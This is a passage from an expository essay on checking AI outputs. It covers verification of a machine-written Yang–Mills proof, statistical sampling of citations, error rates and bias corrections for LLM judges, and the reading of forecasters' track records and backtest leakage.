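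OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists shows how much work the comparison can take. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and OpenAI proved that it is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The written proof runs to 1,147 pages (Lausson, 2026, *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*). A committee of five experts reviewed the result. On 25 November 2026, Douglas, Gross and colleagues reported in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the hard question had been "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". The formal theorem that OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to establish that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. Such a theorem establishes that something with certain properties exists, and if the list of properties is too short,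 something else may have them too. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them, so a reader who had relied on the kernel alone would have been right, but partly by luck.

The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the construction builds on. No kernel could have detected this, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on whose ideas it uses. Credit for the Navier–Stokes result is also in dispute. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reports that two human scientists were working on the same problem when OpenAI assigned its agents to it. To settle such questions, people have to compare the papers and find out what each group knew.

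### Whether a checker gives mathematical knowledge

Philosophers call knowledge a priori if it rests on reasoning rather than observation. Mathematical knowledge is the standard example, but computer proofs have made it harder to classify. In 1977, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map. They reduced the problem to 1,834 graphs, which a computer took over a month to check, and nobody could follow every step of the check. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko concluded that their knowledge was empirical, because it seemed to depend on the premise that carefully written programs reliably give true outputs, which people can learn only by experience.

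Duede and Davey side with another philosopher, Tyler Burge, who compared the computer to memory. A mathematician halfway through a proof may remember proving a lemma that morning and carry on. They rely on the reasoning they remember and do not first test their memory and infer the lemma from its success rate. They may do this unless they have reason to think their memory is faulty. Appel and Haken could rely on their program in the same way because it did what they would have done by hand, and they could have said at any moment which graph it was checking and how. Duede and Davey call such a program mathematically transparent.

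LLMs and other neural networks are not transparent in this sense. Duede and Davey imagine a network that has never misjudged whether four colours are enough for a graph. If it approved all 1,834 graphs, people would have strong inductive evidence for the four colour theorem, but they would not have a priori knowledge of the theorem, because nobody could say what reasoning the network carried out. They would have the same kind of evidence if a mathematical genius with an excellent record but unintelligible explanations vouched for the theorem.

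Suppose an LLM stores a formal proof far too long for anyone to read, and a transparent program checks it line by line as a person would. The program does the checking for people, just as Appel and Haken's program did, so they know a priori that a correct proof exists and therefore that the theorem is true. The LLM's opacity does not matter, because this knowledge comes from the checker. If the LLM outputs only a claim that it has a proof, people again have only inductive evidence.

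The argument depends on whether evidence about the checker is part of the reason for believing the theorem. After the Collatz episode, readers had a specific reason to doubt one version of the kernel, and only facts about software could remove that doubt, which is close to what Tymoczko said. Duede and Davey can reply that such facts show that the machine is fit to do people's reasoning for them, and that the reasoning itself remains the ground for belief. This reply works better for Lean's developers than for most readers, who could not explain how the kernel works and have only heard that it accepted a proof.

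For someone who only has to decide whether to rely on a theorem, the label matters less than the probability of error, and Duede and Davey's argument is useful here. Durán and Formanek could not say where the chain of evidence for a program's reliability ends. With a formal proof, the chain is at least much shorter, because it concerns only the program that checks the proof, which experts can read and test. Readers don't need evidence that the model that wrote the proof is reliable.

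### Checking a sample

Most outputs do not come with a proof. Suppose the hospital's pipeline returns a report with 600 citations. The security officer can open a cited page and see whether it supports the sentence that cites it. At five minutes per citation, checking all 600 would take 50 hours, while checking 60 would take five hours.

If a share p of the citations is wrong, a randomly chosen one is correct with probability 1 − p, and n of them are all correct with probability about (1 − p)ⁿ. If all n turn out to be correct, the officer can rule out any error rate that would have given a clean sample less than a 5 per cent chance. The highest remaining rate satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

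If all 60 checked citations are correct, the error rate is below about 3/60, or 5 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. If 5 per cent or more of the citations were wrong, a sample of 60 would have no errors less than one time in twenty. The 600 citations could still include more than two dozen wrong ones.

If the officer finds errors, the same reasoning applies to the chance of finding that many or fewer. For two errors in 60, the officer adds the chances of finding zero, one and two errors, and solves for the p that makes the total 0.05. The 3 in the rule becomes 4.7 for one error and 6.3 for two.

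| Errors found in 60 checks | Share of sample wrong | Upper bound by the rule | Exact upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 5.0% | 4.9% |
| 1 | 1.7% | 7.9% | 7.7% |
| 2 | 3.3% | 10.5% | 10.1% |

After two errors, the best estimate is 3.3 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 10 per cent. Correcting those two citations leaves the other 540 unchecked, and at the estimated rate they contain about 18 more errors. The officer should also fix the sample size in advance, because checking until the error rate looks acceptable biases the estimate downward.

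The sample has to be random because errors tend to cluster. Suppose 540 of the citations are to well-known pages and are all correct, while half of the 60 citations to obscure documents are wrong. The overall error rate is 5 per cent, but an officer who checks the 60 most familiar pages will find no errors. The formula holds for a random sample however the errors cluster. The officer also has to draw the sample after the report is final, because a supplier who knew which citations the officer would check could get those right and neglect the rest. Numbering the citations in the final file and choosing among them with a random number generator is enough.

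The officer also has to judge each citation correctly. If they miss one error in five, each check counts as only 0.8 of a check, and the bound after 60 clean results rises from 5 per cent to 3/(0.8 × 60), or 6.25 per cent. Testing the officer on a labelled sample could reveal how often they miss errors.

Even if the overall error rate is low, the conclusion may be wrong if it depends on a few claims. Suppose the pumps can run the new encryption only if 12 of the report's 600 claims are all true. A random sample of 60 claims would miss any given one of the 12 nine times out of ten. If each claim had an independent 5 per cent chance of being wrong, all 12 would be right only 54 per cent of the time. The officer should therefore check all 12 and use the other 48 checks on a random sample of the rest. To find the 12, the officer can go through the argument and ask whether the conclusion would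 still hold if each claim in turn were false.

Sometimes there are too many important claims to check them all. If 100 of the citations matter to the conclusion and 500 are background, the officer might draw 45 at random from the first group and 15 from the second, then estimate each group's error rate separately. If 1 of the 45 and 3 of the 15 are wrong, pooling them gives 4 errors in 60, or 6.7 per cent, which understates the overall error rate because the officer checked the better group more heavily. Weighting each group by its size gives (100 × 1/45 + 500 × 3/15) / 600, or about 17 per cent. The error rate among the important claims is the one relevant to the decision, and it is estimated at 2.2 per cent, with an upper bound of about 10.

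Checking a sample of citations can reveal errors only in what the report contains, so it would miss a correction notice that the pipeline had discarded. The officer should keep some of the five hours to search separately for documents that would overturn the conclusion.

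## Measuring how often a judge is wrong, and what its verdict is then worth

Checking thousands of results by hand is impractical. Suppose the hospital's security officer runs a program that scans the hospital's software and reports possible flaws. An engineer can check whether a reported flaw is real by trying to exploit it, which takes about an hour. An LLM judge (an LLM that grades or compares outputs) can read each report and pass or reject it in seconds. The judge will sometimes be wrong, so the officer needs to know how often, and how much a pass should raise their confidence that a flaw is real.

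### Two error rates

The engineer tests 200 reports drawn at random and finds that half describe real flaws and half are false alarms. The officer then runs the judge on this labelled sample.

| | Real flaws | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 90 | 30 |
| Judge rejects | 10 | 70 |

A judge's *sensitivity* is the share of true cases it passes, here 0.9. Its *specificity* is the share of false cases it rejects, here 0.7.

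A single accuracy figure is less useful because it changes with the mix of cases. This judge gets 160 of the 200 reports right, or 80 per cent. If only a tenth of the reports were real, its accuracy would be 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.7, or 72 per cent, and a program that rejected everything would score 90 per cent.

A judge can agree with the truth most of the time and still provide no information. Suppose 95 per cent of reports are real and a program passes 95 per cent of them at random, without reading any. It will agree with the engineer about 90 per cent of the time (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05). *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that a judge can be uninformative at any agreement rate from 50 per cent up to, but not including, 100 per cent.

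### What one verdict is worth

Bayes' rule converts the two error rates into the value of a verdict. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the verdict = odds before × (chance of this verdict if the claim is true) / (chance of this verdict if it is false)

The multiplier for a pass is sensitivity / (1 − specificity) = 0.9 / 0.3 = 3. The multiplier for a rejection is (1 − sensitivity) / specificity = 0.1 / 0.7 = 1/7.

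If half the reports are real, the odds before the verdict are 1 to 1. A pass raises them to 3 to 1, a probability of 75 per cent. If a tenth are real, the odds start at 1 to 9 and a pass raises them to 3 to 9, a probability of 25 per cent. Counting cases gives the same 25 per cent. Of 1,000 reports, 100 are real, and the judge passes 90 of them and 270 of the 900 false alarms. So 90 of the 360 passes are correct.

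At that base rate, the judge's rejections are more reliable than its passes. Only 10 of the 640 rejected reports describe real flaws. An officer who sends the engineer only the passed reports saves 640 hours of testing but misses one in ten real flaws. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a missed flaw could do.

The multiplier of 3 is an estimate. With 100 false alarms in the sample, the 95 per cent interval for the specificity runs from about 0.61 to 0.79, so the multiplier could be anywhere from 2.3 to 4.3. When half the reports are real, the probability that a report that passes is real could therefore be anywhere from 70 to 81 per cent. A second pass from the same judge would not multiply the odds by another 3, because a judge that is wrong about a report once will probably be wrong about it again.

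### From single verdicts to totals

The officer may care less about any one report than about what share of a scanner's reports are real, for instance when choosing between two scanners. The tempting estimate is the judge's pass rate, but this is biased. If the true share is t, the judge passes 0.9 of the real flaws and 0.3 of the false alarms, so

pass rate = 0.9 × t + 0.3 × (1 − t) = 0.3 + 0.6 × t

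| True share of real flaws | Judge's pass rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 36% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 90% | 84% |

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that a judge with these same error rates gives a pass rate that is too high when the true share is below 75 per cent and too low when it is above. Judging more reports does not remove this bias. In the paper's simulations with 1,000 judged cases, the usual 95 per cent interval around the pass rate almost never contained the true share, except at a few values where the bias was small.

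The epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It solves the equation above for t. In general,

pass rate = sensitivity × t + (1 − specificity) × (1 − t)

Collecting the terms in t gives

pass rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × t + (1 − specificity)

and therefore

true rate = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

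If the judge passes 60 per cent of a scanner's reports, the estimated share of flaws that are real is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.3 / 0.6, or 50 per cent. The formula can also give impossible answers, such as −8 per cent for a pass rate of 25 per cent. A small negative number may be due to chance, but a large one suggests that the judge's error rates have changed since the officer measured them.

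The denominator is known as *Youden's J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts have nothing to do with the truth. Here it is 0.6. Dividing by J also magnifies the uncertainty, as the approximate variance of the estimate shows:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + t² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁] / J²

Here p is the pass rate, n is the number of judged reports without labels, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of false alarms and real flaws in the labelled sample. With 1,000 unlabelled reports and the engineer's 200 labels, the variance is about 0.00275, which gives a 95 per cent interval of 50 per cent plus or minus 10 points.

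This result is disappointing because the officer could have ignored the judge and used only the engineer's 200 labels. They are a random sample in which half the flaws are real, and they give an interval of plus or minus 7 points. Lee and colleagues work out when the correction beats using the labels directly. For that to happen, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity must score above about 85 per cent on both, even with unlimited cases to judge. None of the seven judges they tested met this condition on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers, but a small model met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

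### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, a newer method that Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2023, makes better use of the same labels. It calculates how much the judge's average exceeds the humans' average on the labelled cases, then subtracts that difference from the judge's average on the rest, without estimating sensitivity or specificity. In the engineer's sample, the judge passed 120 reports and only 100 were real, so its pass rate was 10 points too high. If it passes 60 per cent of the next 1,000 reports, the estimate is 60 − 10 = 50 per cent.

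A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge a weight, λ:

estimate = humans' average on labelled cases + λ × (judge's average on unlabelled cases − judge's average on labelled cases)

Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. The best value depends on how closely the judge's verdicts track the truth. In this example it is about 0.52.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
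|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rate | 60% | ± 3 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 50% | ± 10 points |
| Engineer's 200 labels alone | 50% | ± 7 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 50% | ± 7 points |
| PPI++ | 50% | ± 6 points |

The raw pass rate has the narrowest interval and is the only wrong answer in the table.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen whenever the judge is imperfect and the labelled cases are a random sample of the cases in question. The paper also compares the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, using about 40 to 50 human labels for each pair. The 90 per cent intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen, which is too wide to be informative.

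Rogan–Gladen works better when the labels come from an older batch with a different base rate. Suppose the officer labelled reports from a scanner whose flaws were real 75 per cent of the time. The judge also passed 75 per cent of those reports, so prediction-powered inference makes no correction. If a new scanner's flaws are real only half the time, the judge passes 60 per cent, and prediction-powered inference gives 60 per cent. Rogan–Gladen still gives 50 per cent, because it uses the judge's error rates rather than the share of real flaws in the old sample. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. The officer should prefer PPI++ when the engineer can label a random sample of the new reports, and consider Rogan–Gladen when only old labels are available. Using Rogan–Gladen this way assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for both scanners.

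### When error rates do not transfer

A judge's error rates can differ widely between sources. In Chen and colleagues' Chatbot Arena data, GPT-4o-mini had a J of 0.43 when comparing Claude Opus 4 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 0.14 when comparing it with Qwen3-235B. The samples are small, but the gap is wide. Error rates also depend on the judge's instructions. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), LLM judges saw a few worked examples before grading answers to questions about videos. Judges whose examples contained more acceptances tended to accept more answers, with correlations of 0.76 and 0.79 on two datasets. An officer who edits the judge's prompt should therefore measure its error rates again.

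*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tests what happens when someone measures a judge's error rates on one model's answers and applies them to another's. Two fairly small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known right answers, and showed their reasoning. Two larger models, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read that reasoning with the final answer removed and judged whether it led to the right one. Fiedler used a third of the questions to measure the judges' errors and the rest to compare the models.

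On the 717 biology questions, Gemma 3's true accuracy was 76.6 per cent and Qwen's was 71.8 per cent. Mistral Large passed 99 per cent of Qwen's correct answers but only 75 per cent of Gemma's, and it was poor at catching wrong answers from either. Its J was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. The table shows the estimated lead of Gemma over Qwen in percentage points, with 95 per cent intervals.

| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
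|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw pass rates | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan–Gladen, error rates from Qwen only | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

Correcting with Qwen's error rates made the comparison worse. When two models share one set of error rates, the Rogan–Gladen estimate of their difference is the raw difference divided by J. The raw difference of −12.7 had the wrong sign, and dividing it by 0.38 gave about −33. The interval excluded zero by a wide margin, so a reader who saw only the corrected figures would have been confident that Qwen was better. Using separate error rates for each model removed this false confidence but produced an interval too wide to use.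 PPI++ gave the difference the correct sign but overstated its size.

Part of the judges' low sensitivity for Gemma may be due to the test's design. The judges had to decide whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient, but the ground truth recorded only whether the final letter was right, so a judge that rejected a lucky guess would have been marked wrong. This would not make the comparison valid, but it is a reason to check that a judge is asked to assess the same thing the labels record.

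Fiedler recommends reporting J separately for each model, along with the difference between the two values and its interval. This would have given clear warning in biology but not in maths, where the judges' J values for the two models were close enough for chance to explain the gap. The models were nearly tied in maths, with Gemma ahead by 0.3 points, but Rogan–Gladen with shared error rates put Gemma behind by 8.9 points under one judge and 5.7 under the other, and both intervals excluded zero. When two sources are nearly tied, even a small difference in how the judge treats them can determine which one seems better.

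The same applies to the officer's choice between scanners. If one scanner writes long, confident reports and the other writes terse ones, the judge may pass more of the first scanner's false alarms, so the engineer should label some reports from each. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) similarly divides a single source's outputs into groups and allows the judge a different error rate in each.

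### When the judge is no better than what it grades

New AI models are often better than the models available to judge them, which can reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and marks other models by comparing their answers with its own. A model that gets those 80 right and 5 more differs from the judge on 5 questions, so it scores 95. A better model that gets the same 80 right and 15 more differs on 15, so it scores 85. Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal always happens when the questions have two possible answers and the models get every question right that the judge does.

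Human labels can correct the bias, but Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on how many labels the judge can save. Even with unlimited judged cases, the best unbiased method makes each human label worth at most 1 / (1 − ρ²) labels used without the judge, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. If the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time but no more often than the graded model is right, ρ² cannot exceed one half, so the judge can at best halve the number of human labels needed.

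An example shows where the factor of two comes from. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. The judge rejects all 100 wrong answers and 100 right ones, which is the most helpful way for it to make 100 mistakes. Every answer it passes is right, so the only uncertainty left is about the 200 rejected answers, half of which are wrong. The variance of a yes-or-no quantity with probability q is q(1 − q). Without the judge, the total over the 1,000 answers is 1,000 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 90. With the judge, it is 200 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 50. Each label used with the judge is therefore worth 90/50 = 1.8 labels used without it. If the model and the judge each made only 10 mistakes, the figure would be 9.9/5 = 1.98. It approaches two as both improve but never reaches it.

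In practice, the savings were often smaller. On MMLU, an older multiple-choice benchmark, the value of a label stayed below two except when the leading models of 2024 judged a much weaker one. On MT-Bench, which compares chatbots' replies, the value came close to two for some models. Letting the judge state a probability instead of a plain verdict raised the value slightly, but it remained below two when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5.

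The proof assumes that judging an answer is about as hard as producing it. It therefore does not apply to checking a factorization by multiplying the factors, or to checking a formal proof with a proof kernel, because these checks can be far more accurate than whatever produced the result. A judge that makes fewer mistakes than the model it grades can also save more labels. If it makes half as many mistakes, each label can be worth up to four labels used without the judge.

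A judge that is clearly more accurate than the source it judges may still save little labelling. The officer's judge is right 80 per cent of the time about a scanner that is right 50 per cent of the time. Its ρ² is 0.375, so each of the engineer's labels is worth at most 1.6 labels used without the judge.

### How many labels to collect

The number of labels needed depends on how precise the estimate must be for the decision. For the officer's judge, if half the flaws are real and unlabelled reports are unlimited, an interval of plus or minus 5 points requires about 240 labels with PPI++, 380 with no judge and 640 with Rogan–Gladen. An interval twice as wide requires a quarter as many.

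Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for planning this when the number of cases is limited:

effective number of labels = labels / (1 − ρ² × (1 − labels/total cases))

With 200 labels among 1,200 reports, the officer's judge makes those labels as informative as about 291 would be without it. Arawjo considers a judge worthwhile when ρ² is at least 0.4 and not worth using when it is below 0.2. The officer's judge falls just short of 0.4. Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels for each condition under comparison, and his software reports no corrected results with fewer than 15. These minimums are meant to keep the method dependable, but the answer can still be imprecise. With 30 labels, the officer's interval would be about plus or minus 14 points.

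Finding out what a single verdict is worth may take more labels, because each error rate depends on only one kind of case. If 90 per cent of reports were real, a random sample of 200 would contain about 20 false alarms, and the interval for the specificity would run from roughly 0.5 to 0.9. A pass would then multiply the odds that a report is real by between 1.8 and 9. The engineer could look for more false alarms to label, but the sample would no longer be random, so the officer could not use it for prediction-powered inference without adjusting for how the engineer chose it. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes a planned form of uneven sampling, in which an LLM rates every case and humans rate more of the types that it predicts poorly.

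The officer should also keep the labelled sample separate from any cases used to improve the judge. If someone adjusts the prompt after looking at the judge's mistakes on these 200 reports, the judge will appear more accurate on them than it is on new ones.

The correction is needed even when agreement on the sample is high. Arawjo simulated comparisons between conditions that were equally good. When the judge used a rating scale, tests on its raw scores found false differences most often at agreement levels between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually describe as almost perfect. This is probably because a small bias looks like a clear difference when the judge makes little random error. For yes-or-no verdicts, higher agreement reduced the risk. But in one simulation with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.81, about 37 per cent of tests still found a difference that did not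 exist, instead of the intended 5 per cent.

### When the experts disagree

All of these calculations treat the human labels as correct. Mistakes in the labels can make a good judge look bad, especially when one kind of case is rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 reports are real and the engineer mislabels 5 per cent of each kind. The engineer will label 140 reports as real: 95 that are real and 45 that are not. The judge passes about 86 of the 95 and 14 of the 45, so its measured sensitivity is 99/140, or 71 per cent, although its true sensitivity is 90 per cent. This assumes that the engineer and the judge make mistakes independently. If they tend to get the same reports wrong, the judge can look better than it is.

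For questions of fact, the officer can have a second engineer test the reports and can decide in advance how to resolve disagreements. This is less useful for questions of judgement, such as whether a flaw is serious. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) re-examined three sets of human ratings that researchers had used to test LLM judges. In one, six people scored 400 commit messages, which are programmers' notes describing a change to their code, on a scale from 0 to 4. When they rated how well a message explained the reason for the change, all six gave the same score for only 21 per cent of the messages. For nearly half, their scores were at least two points apart. The original study had combined ratings like these into a single label and treated it as the truth.

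He and colleagues instead compare the judge with a person. They set aside one rater, measure how closely that rater agrees with the median of the others, and repeat this for each rater. On all three sets, the best judge from the original study did worse overall on this test than people did. Judges sometimes seemed to beat people on the most disputed items, but much of that advantage arose because researchers pick those items for the raters' disagreement, so the raters are bound to score badly against one another. On disputed summaries of computer code, a human rater who had no part in picking the items showed the same apparent advantage.

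How experts give their labels also matters. An engineer who thinks a flaw could reasonably count as either serious or not serious still has to tick one box, and may choose out of habit. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, suggest asking raters to mark every answer they consider reasonable. They compared five commercial LLMs as judges of whether online comments were toxic. The judge that ranked best under the usual method performed 34 per cent worse than the one they chose after allowing for comments with more than one reasonable rating.

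If the engineers consider both answers reasonable for 40 of the 200 reports, the officer can calculate the judge's error rates from the other 160 and list the 40 separately. Those error rates apply only to clear cases. For a disputed report, the judge's verdict is better treated as one more opinion. Based on the evidence from He and colleagues, that opinion is probably worth somewhat less than another engineer's.

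## Reading a track record

Forecasts, unlike the scanner's reports, don't need an engineer to label them once the outcomes are known. Suppose the hospital's security officer wants to know how likely the infusion pump maker is to deliver the new encryption by the end of 2028, and is considering a company that sells forecasts. The company cannot explain its probability in a way the officer could check, but it can show how its earlier forecasts turned out. Goldman valued such records because a novice can sometimes read them without expertise. Reading them well still requires some arithmetic and asking where the record came from.

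### The Brier score

The usual measure of a probability forecast is the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80 per cent scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

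The Brier score is one of the *proper* measures mentioned earlier, which reward honest reports. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, which describes a contest for AI forecasters, give a short proof. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability q but reports p, then

expected score = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The stated probability p affects only the term (p − q)², which is smallest when p equals the forecaster's belief q. A forecaster who believes 70 per cent expects a score of 0.21 from saying 70 per cent and 0.30 from saying 100 per cent. Without the squaring, saying 100 per cent instead of 70 would improve the expected score from 0.42 to 0.30.

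Honesty gives the best expected score, but it may not give the best chance of winning a contest. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, describe a forecaster in 2023 who faces many questions about American politics in 2025 and gives each party an even chance of winning the presidency. Suppose 20 answers all depend on who wins. An honest forecaster says 50 per cent throughout and scores 0.25. One who bets on a single winner and answers 95 or 5 per cent accordingly scores 0.0025 if the guess is right and 0.9025 if it is wrong, an average of about 0.45. In a large contest, somebody who guessed right will probably come first, so a first place is weaker evidence of skill than it sounds.

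### Calibration and telling cases apart

A forecaster is *calibrated* if events given a probability of x per cent happen x per cent of the time. *Resolution* is the ability to tell cases apart, so that the events a forecaster rates as likely really do happen more often than the others. In 1973, Allan Murphy published a formula that separates the two:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution

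Suppose the company has made 100 forecasts and used only two probabilities.

| Forecast | Number of forecasts | Events that happened | Share that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40 | 28 | 70% |
| 10% | 60 | 12 | 20% |

Of the 100 events, 40 happened. The uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 and depends only on the questions. The calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's forecast and the share of its events that happened, which is 0.4 × (0.8 − 0.7)² + 0.6 × (0.1 − 0.2)² = 0.01. The resolution is the average squared gap between each group's share and the overall share, which is 0.4 × (0.7 − 0.4)² + 0.6 × (0.2 − 0.4)² = 0.06. The Brier score is 0.24 + 0.01 − 0.06 = 0.19.

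A rival who said 40 per cent every time would be perfectly calibrated and score 0.24, but would not help the officer tell one event from another. The company is more useful despite its overconfidence. The officer can correct for that overconfidence by reading the company's 80 per cent forecasts as 70 and its 10 per cent forecasts as 20, which would have brought the score down to 0.18. This correction works only if the company stays overconfident in the same way, and it cannot add resolution that the forecasts lack.

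Good overall calibration can also hide errors that cancel out. If a forecaster gives a 50 per cent chance to each of 100 election outcomes and 100 product launches, and 70 of the election outcomes and 30 of the launches happen, the combined record looks perfect. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on an analysis of about a million questions from four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

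### How many questions it takes

Suppose two forecasters answer the same question, one saying p and the other r, and x is the outcome. The first forecaster's lead on that question is

(r − x)² − (p − x)² = r² − p² − 2x(r − p)

Only x is uncertain, and its variance is q(1 − q), so the variance of the lead is 4(r − p)² × q(1 − q). If the forecasts typically differ by 15 points and each event has about a 50 per cent chance of happening, the standard deviation is 0.15 per question. Averaging over n independent questions divides the standard deviation by the square root of n, which gives a standard error of 0.015 for 100 questions. The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured lead.

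| Resolved questions | 95% interval around the measured lead |
|---|---|
| 16 | ± 0.074 |
| 100 | ± 0.029 |
| 350 | ± 0.016 |
| 1,400 | ± 0.008 |

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that a test needs about 350 questions to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true lead of 0.02, and about 1,400 for a lead of 0.01. A lead of 0.02 is substantial. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) reports a gap of that size between superforecasters (people selected for their accuracy in earlier forecasting contests), who scored 0.081, and the best LLM, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 0.101.

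Published records are often much shorter. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, compared them with prices on the prediction market Polymarket for 16 US Senate races. Its *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) gives Brier scores of 0.086 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for Polymarket, assuming that the Democrat won the Alaska race, which was still too close to call. Where it printed both final forecasts for a race, they typically differed by about 8 points. Even if the races were independent and the formula above applied, the superforecasters' lead of 0.015 would have an interval of about plus or minus 0.04.

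The races were not independent either. In Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Michigan, the superforecasters gave the Democrat a better chance than Polymarket did, and all four Democrats won. One national swing towards the Democrats could have produced all four results, so they amount to fewer than four separate tests.

A long record can mislead too. Before relying on one, the officer should ask:

- Did the forecaster make these forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes?
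- Does the record include all of the forecasts?
- How many other forecasters or versions competed, and who picked this one?
- What simple baseline did it beat?
- Do its questions resemble mine?

### Forecasts made after the event

Waiting for events takes months or years, so developers of AI forecasters often *backtest* them. They limit a system to information from before some past date and ask it about events that have happened since. If later information reaches the system (*leakage*), its score will overstate its skill.

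Paleka and colleagues found several ways this can happen. One is that the choice of questions can reveal the answers. Suppose a developer running a backtest in 2025 includes a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a system that knows the question has already resolved can infer that she died before then. At least 3.8 per cent of the questions in one published set had this kind of flaw, as did at least 10 per cent in another.

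Search engines can also reveal later events, even when results are limited by date. A search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020 returned results about American politics, although few people connected the date with politics until the Capitol riot in 2021. Developers' stated training cutoffs are also unreliable, because a model may know about later events. When Paleka and colleagues told a version of GPT-4o that its knowledge ended a month later than it normally stated, it described a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents that took place after its official cutoff. They acknowledge that it may have guessed, because newspapers had already discussed a possible visit.

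The standard check for leakage is to compare a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this check cannot identify leakage. They scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none could have memorised an answer. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions. A model has the most information about the period just before its cutoff. That information goes out of date, so the model's forecasts get worse with time even if it has memorised nothing.

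Zhang and Stadie also prove that no number of scores can distinguish this effect from leakage. If a model's Brier score on events before its cutoff is 0.15, its score without leakage could in principle be anything from 0.15 to 1.

A little leakage can also reduce a model's error a lot. Suppose that, without leakage, a model would give a probability of 40 per cent to an event that happened, for a squared error of 0.36. If a half-remembered news story moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70 per cent, the error falls by three quarters, to 0.09. In general, moving the forecast a share w of the way to the truth removes a share w(2 − w) of the squared error.

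Measuring leakage requires an outside reference. One is a reliable cutoff date. Real skill should change gradually around that date, while memorised answers stop abruptly, so leakage should produce a jump in errors. Another is a similar model whose training ended before any of the events in question. Using these methods, Zhang and Stadie found signs of leakage at the cutoff for one leading model. They found no significant signs in five others that had looked suspicious on the standard check, though they could have missed a small effect.

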